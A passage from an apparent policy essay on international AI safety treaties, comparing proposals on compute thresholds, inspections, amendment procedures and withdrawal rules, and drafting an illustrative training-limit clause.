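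The opposing worry is that the channel will satisfy people who would otherwise demand limits. Malhotra and colleagues found this effect with companies' voluntary environmental programmes, and a summit announcement that mentions "super intelligence" could well reassure voters in the same way. Some American officials also appear to see the dialogue as an end point. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead.

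These statements make it unlikely that the channel will grow into binding limits under this administration, but they also make it hard to argue that the channel has replaced any. No agreement on thresholds or inspections was ready to sign in September. ABC News quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who thinks that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but that their rivalry makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". If she is right, the two governments could realistically have agreed only to a vague channel or to none.

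The channel also has some value even if no limits follow. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials argue the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A single phone call could also prevent a malfunction from being mistaken for an attack. The United States has kept and even tightened its chip controls, its strongest source of leverage, so it could still offer access to chips later in return for limits or inspections. The controls may, however, give China a reason to doubt American goodwill.

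The trust-building view would look much stronger if the United States and China agreed on the first item on Yuyuan Tantian's list, a shared definition of a major risk. Ministers in Seoul had promised to produce proposals on much the same question before the Paris summit, but China did not sign that pledge. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariffs and an expiring trade truce will also take up their time.

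## Which parts of an AI safety agreement can wait, and what protects them?

Researchers have designed AI agreements that would require much more of governments than the US-China dialogue does. Even the strictest design leaves some matters for later, and the researchers disagree about which ones to defer.

### What five proposals settle and what they postpone

The proposal that postpones the most is *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. States would first agree on an objective, some principles and a conference of the parties. They would leave every other institution to later protocols so that they could sign quickly.

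An early safety protocol would then sort AI systems into four levels of risk. Systems of negligible risk would need no common rules, and systems of manageable risk would need a licence. Only an international laboratory could develop riskier systems, and nobody could develop the most dangerous ones until better safeguards existed. A political council would decide how much risk to tolerate, and a scientific commission would estimate how much each system poses. Cass-Beggs and colleagues concede that the methods for making these estimates are at an early stage, and recommend relying on the most cautious ones. The first decisions would therefore depend more on this caution than on the four levels.

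*Beyond a piecemeal approach* recommends putting more into the framework from the start. The framework would ban developing advanced systems that can plan over long periods, might pursue goals their developers did not intend, or are very easy to misuse. An existing or new institution would check compliance immediately. If states refused that, the framework could set up a basic system that the conference could develop without needing a protocol. It would also list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with dates.

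These bans contain no numbers, and some would be hard to apply. Models already complete software tasks that take skilled people more than a day. A government could argue that a ban on long-range planning covers every leading model, or none yet.

Scholefield and colleagues propose firm duties but would let national AI safety institutes set the compute threshold, revise it and decide how to count compute. Developers above the threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, security and management. States would have to pause development if the institutes judged the risk unacceptable. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computation they use.

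The most complete text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates halting the race to superintelligence. Their draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. States would have 120 days to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared facility. Annexes would define AI chips more precisely and explain how to monitor chip production. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and expect that a real treaty might keep them out of the main text.

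*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a similar limit on compute and postpones deciding the conditions for relaxing it. A new organisation would have five years to propose how states can tell that further development is safe.

| | *Beyond a piecemeal approach* | Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
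| Threshold | Banned types of system, no number | Four risk levels, in a protocol | Required now, safety institutes set the number | 10<sup>24</sup> operations, adjustable | Compute limit now, conditions for relaxing it later |
| Verification | Immediate, basic if necessary | In the safety protocol | Audits and reporting now, some chip-based methods later | Inspections and chip tracking now, some methods in annexes | Left to other proposals |
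| Institution | Existing or new body from the start | Conference first, five bodies by protocol | National safety institutes | Executive council and technical body | New organisation from the start |
| Voting | No rule proposed | No rule proposed | No rule proposed | Consensus of an executive council, at first the United States and China | Parties must agree on the conditions |
| Exit | No rule proposed | No rule proposed | No rule proposed | 12 months' notice, and the state gives up its large clusters | Ends after 5 years, or 7 if extended; 4 months' notice |

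Three of the five proposals have no rule on exit. As Finke points out, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies a default for such treaties. A state generally cannot withdraw without the others' consent, unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. Drafters who postpone the subject therefore choose a strict rule with an uncertain exception. A cautious government might refuse to sign on those terms, and a bolder one might sign and later claim the exception.

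### When a gap does little harm

The MIRI draft can fairly safely leave "AI chip" undefined for now. Its rule on clusters counts total computing capacity, whatever kind of chip supplies it, so inspectors could apply the rule before anyone finished the definition.

Monitoring devices built into chips can wait for a similar reason. Scher and colleagues think engineers need two to five years to make the devices secure against a competent state, but inspectors would have physical access to the chips in the meantime. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial intelligence the most feasible way to verify an agreement, followed by remote sensing, inspections and chip-based methods. States could begin with the easier methods and add the others as they become practical.

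Deferring the inspectors' right of entry is riskier, because the states that host the data centres would benefit from the gap. The first agreement should also set the voting rule, because a state that benefits from a blank annex will prefer a rule that lets it keep the annex blank.

The conditions for ending a limit are much easier to postpone than the limit itself. While the limit applies, a company that wants to train larger models has a reason to fund safety research and press for workable conditions. Without a limit, the same company benefits from every month of delay.

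Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that agreeing to share the profits from AI should not wait, even though nobody yet knows how large they will be. States are more likely, they argue, to accept and honour a promise to share gains if they make it before the gains arrive. That is plausible, although the likely winners are already easier to identify than in 2024.

Some details also depend on one another, so postponing only one of them can leave a loophole. The MIRI team calculates that 16 H100 chips would need about two years to complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so a secret cluster just below the size limit would be a slow way to cheat. If states later lowered the threshold to 10<sup>23</sup> without revising the cluster limit, the same chips could break the new threshold in about 73 days. Annexes on thresholds and cluster sizes therefore need the same timetable, and preferably the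 same body to revise them.

### AI's speed argues against blanks and against permanent numbers

The ozone negotiators needed only 30 months to get from their convention to the Montreal Protocol, but AI can change a great deal in that time. METR reported in November 2026 that AI models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time.

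If the trend continued, time horizons would double about eight times in 30 months, a roughly 300-fold increase. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, which would grow to about 8,700 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. This is not a forecast, because METR's tasks are largely software tasks and the trend could slow down or speed up. But negotiators who spend 30 months writing a protocol could easily finish after the models it covers have gone out of use.

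Fixed numbers also go out of date quickly. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report runs above 10<sup>26</sup>. The same threshold today would miss most of these models, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of the compute behind Claude had typically been too high. Inspectors therefore cannot enforce a compute threshold with published estimates and would need the developers' own records.

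Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. A later estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, from December 2025, is that it falls to about a sixth. Suppose a treaty limits training to 10<sup>24</sup> operations and nothing else slows progress. Developers could then match today's 10<sup>26</sup>-operation models without exceeding the limit after a little over four years at the first rate, or about two and a half at the second.

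This is why the MIRI draft also restricts research into better training methods. Without such restrictions, states would have to keep lowering the threshold until it covered ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable. But a research ban is harder to define and much more intrusive than a limit on data centres, so many governments would probably want to postpone it. At the lower rate of progress, a fixed threshold would become 27 times looser after three years without a research ban.

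A threshold that applies from the first day and can be changed quickly solves both problems. The proposals differ on how quickly. Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil under which states would meet at least once a year to review the threshold. The MIRI draft has a review conference every three years but lets a technical body adjust thresholds in between.

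The starting limit will probably be too low or too high. Setting it too low delays useful medicines, software and other products, while setting it too high may let a company train a dangerous model that nobody can recall. Anyone who takes that danger seriously therefore has reason to prefer a low limit. A government that doubts the danger will see mostly the delays, and may also suspect its rivals of keeping the limit low to hold it back.

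### Rules for the meantime

A deadline protects an unfinished provision only if missing it hurts the states that would rather wait, as it did under the rules on ozone and nuclear exports.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had an unusually strong default rule. If a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Vetoing that vote would bring the sanctions back, so no permanent member could use its veto to block their return. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China disputed the procedure's validity.

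The MIRI draft has a similar default for chip factories. A factory without an acceptable tracking system must stop producing AI chips until the technical body approves one. Chipmakers and their governments would therefore want to finish the tracking annex as soon as possible.

Governments can foresee how a strict default would hurt them, and may refuse to sign. They may also sign and change the date later, as the EU did with its rules for high-risk AI. The United States, Russia and China all voted for the Iran procedure, but it applied to Iran, and they would be more reluctant to accept one that applied to themselves. Governments would be more likely to accept a mild default that becomes stricter on a known schedule, because each could work out the worst case before signing.

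States can also protect what they defer by accepting interim duties, which means applying part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force or before they finish the details. They applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization took over in 1995. The nuclear test-ban treaty has never entered into force, but its organisation runs a network of about 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017.

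The test-ban treaty also shows the weakness of interim arrangements. On-site inspections can begin only after the treaty enters into force, and governments that already receive the monitoring data have less reason to ratify quickly. The United States and China have signed the treaty but not ratified it. They would probably accept interim duties on AI more readily than permanent ones, largely because interim duties would be easier to stop applying.

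### Changing the details without a new treaty

An interim rule becomes outdated if every change to it needs ratification. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea had this problem in the 1960s, when an amendment could take effect only if two-thirds of the parties accepted it. Governments adopted several sets of amendments from 1966 onwards, but too few parties accepted them for any to take effect.

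The 1974 version reversed the procedure for technical rules. An amendment now takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant shipping. States that object are not bound. This procedure is one reason governments have been able to amend the convention so often.

The right to object can make a rule useless if the state whose compliance matters most uses it. Norway objected to the whaling commission's zero limit on commercial catches and still hunts whales commercially. An AI treaty could lose most of its effect if the leading developer's government objected to a lower threshold. If drafters copied the shipping rule but counted computing capacity instead of ships, the United States could probably block any amendment alone, since it appears to host more than half of the world's AI computing capacity.

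Majority voting without a right to object would close that gap, as it did for the ozone adjustments. But the United States would have legal as well as political reasons to resist. A US appeals court ruled in 2006 that certain later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol were not enforceable as domestic law. It warned that treating them as enforceable would raise constitutional problems, because an international body would in effect write American law.

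States can also give a standing body the power to update annexes. The International Civil Aviation Organization has a council of 36 states that adopts technical standards by a two-thirds vote. The standards take effect unless a majority of the organization's member states disapproves, and a state that cannot comply must declare how its own rules differ. The United States and China both sit on the council, and they accept this arrangement partly because their airlines need to land in other countries. AI companies have no equivalent need, unless the treaty makes access to chips or markets depend on following the annexes.

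The bodies in the AI proposals would have trouble when the major powers disagree. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. Either the United States or China could block that approval, so a company whose government objected would only have to wait a month.

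Scholefield and colleagues would rely on national safety institutes, which already have some of the necessary expertise, but they do not explain what happens if two institutes prefer different thresholds. The institutes are also not independent of their governments. In 2025, the Trump administration dropped the word "safety" from the American institute's name. China had no official institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

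A technical body could also become a target for lobbying. Publishing its drafts and setting a firm limit on how far it can change a number would reduce that risk. These safeguards would also slow the body down, and delay matters more for AI than for aircraft.

### Protocols written in parallel, and dates when duties end

Negotiators can write a framework and its first protocols at the same time, as the UN is attempting with taxes. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 119 to 9, with 43 abstentions, to start negotiations on a framework convention on international tax cooperation and two early protocols. One protocol will cover taxes on services that companies sell across borders, often online. In February 2025 the negotiating committee chose tax disputes for the other.

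Governments can see from the start what the framework is likely to lead to, and they can trade a concession in one text for a gain in another, as in the earlier example of chips and inspections.

The tax talks have not yet shown that the method works. The United States walked out in February 2025. The committee continued its work in 2026 and is due to send the convention and both protocols to the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Each state will be free to join the convention without joining either protocol. An AI framework could make the safety protocol compulsory, much as the conventional weapons treaty requires new members to accept at least two protocols, but the reluctant states might then join neither the framework nor the protocol.

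Parallel drafting also takes a lot of work. If the framework cannot open for signature until the protocol is ready, the hardest issue can delay both, as the missing annex has done for the Pandemic Agreement. Letting the framework go ahead alone avoids that delay but again leaves the protocol for later. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest that a core group could adopt the safety protocol first. This would be quicker, but the protocol would restrain most frontier training only if the group included the United States and China.

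The major powers have accepted expiry clauses more readily than any other safeguard. The 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons had a 15-year term, and its 2010 successor had a ten-year term that could be extended by five years. Koremenos's model suggests that a known end date makes signing less risky, so a government may accept a stricter limit, or one whose details are still rough.

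But giving the limit an expiry date helps those who want no limit. The Kyoto Protocol's first emission limits ended in 2012, and the amendment setting the next ones didn't enter into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. Finke acknowledges that AI developers who expect a limit to lapse could spend its final years preparing to expand.

The five-year plan has this weakness too. If the parties disagree about the conditions for relaxing the limit, they can agree on a two-year extension or end the treaty. A state that wants to resume unrestricted training can reject every proposal and refuse the extension. Finke suggests that approval by some signatories might be enough, though the largest powers would presumably insist on being among them.

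A safer agreement would keep the limit in force until the parties agree to change it, and put the expiry date on a benefit instead. For example, a state could lose access to foreign chips if it had not admitted inspectors within a year. Exporters already control that access, so they could enforce this rule without a court. China might accept this if the chips were worth enough to it. The United States designs most of the leading chips, so it would need a different incentive, such as inspections in China.

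The right to withdraw also limits what a state risks by signing. Finke proposes four months' notice, because a company has built a frontier data centre in about that time and members might need to respond if an outsider caught up. Scher and colleagues propose 12 months, during which the departing state must remove or disable its large clusters. At the current rate METR estimates, AI time horizons would roughly double in four months and grow tenfold in 12.

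The better period depends on whether outsiders or departing members pose the greater danger. The United States and China have most of the capacity, so the longer period seems more useful in a treaty that includes both. Neither government would be likely to hand over its data centres if it withdrew.

### A threshold clause with protection built in

The earlier example of a training clause left its number to an annex, and a single added sentence supplied a default. The version below adds the other safeguards. It is invented, and assumes that both the United States and China are parties:

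An AI safety agreement can leave future training limits, changes to technical rules and permanent inspection rules until after signature if binding rules apply in the meantime. For example, a treaty could prohibit training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, counting all stages of training, unless the party's national authority has first approved a safety assessment. The limit would fall to one-third of its previous level every 12 months unless two-thirds of the parties, including China and the United States, decided otherwise. A technical body could lower the limit immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the reduction would lapse after 90 days unless the same majority confirmed it. The body could also change how computation is counted and which chip clusters a party must declare, on 60 days' notice, unless one-third of the parties objected. From signature, each party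 would apply the rules provisionally, require developers to report every run above one-tenth of the limit, and admit inspectors under interim rules. A party that had not admitted inspectors within 12 months would lose its access to chips under the treaty until it did. The parties would review the rules after five years, but the rules would remain in force until the parties amended them, and a party could withdraw on 12 months' notice.

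States would adopt first versions of both annexes with the treaty. They could postpone permanent inspection rules, better safety tests, chip-based monitoring and the conditions for relaxing the limit.

Suppose a company again plans a run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations without a safety assessment. Its government must stop the run from the day it signs the agreement, because paragraph 5 applies the limit provisionally. If the conference then reaches no decision for 30 months, the limit falls twice, to about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A deadlock therefore makes the rule stricter on paper, so states that want larger runs have to propose a change.

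The limit's strictness in practice depends on how much training methods improve. The table shows how much computation a developer would have needed when the agreement was signed to build the best model that the limit allows after 30 months without an assessment.

| Limit | If methods improve threefold a year | If methods improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 8.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
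| Falls to a third every year | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 9.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The yearly reductions roughly keep pace with the slower rate of progress. At the faster rate, the limit becomes about ten times looser in 30 months, so the technical body would have to use its emergency power to reduce it further, and China or the United States could let each emergency reduction lapse. The parties could schedule larger yearly reductions, but if progress then slowed, the limit would soon cover harmless models.

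Annex A would also need regular revision. After four reductions the limit would be about 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which 16 H100 chips could complete in about three months. By then the technical body would have to require states to declare smaller clusters, and each reduction would make hidden clusters harder to find. The clause can therefore control training for several years, but not indefinitely.

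Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept this clause today. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist, and they suggest building up to the agreement in stages. Automatic reductions would probably meet the most resistance, because each government would have to accept future limits that it could not cancel alone. The United States might also seek Senate approval for provisional application before signing, which would remove much of its speed advantage.

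If negotiators had to give something up, they would lose least by conceding the emergency power, since either major power could undo it within 90 days. They could also accept slower reductions or a higher starting limit. They should keep the reporting duty and the inspectors' right of entry, because without them no government could tell whether another was keeping to any limit. Unlike a blank annex, a fixed limit of 10<sup>25</sup> with inspections would still stop the company's run, though the limit would become looser every year.
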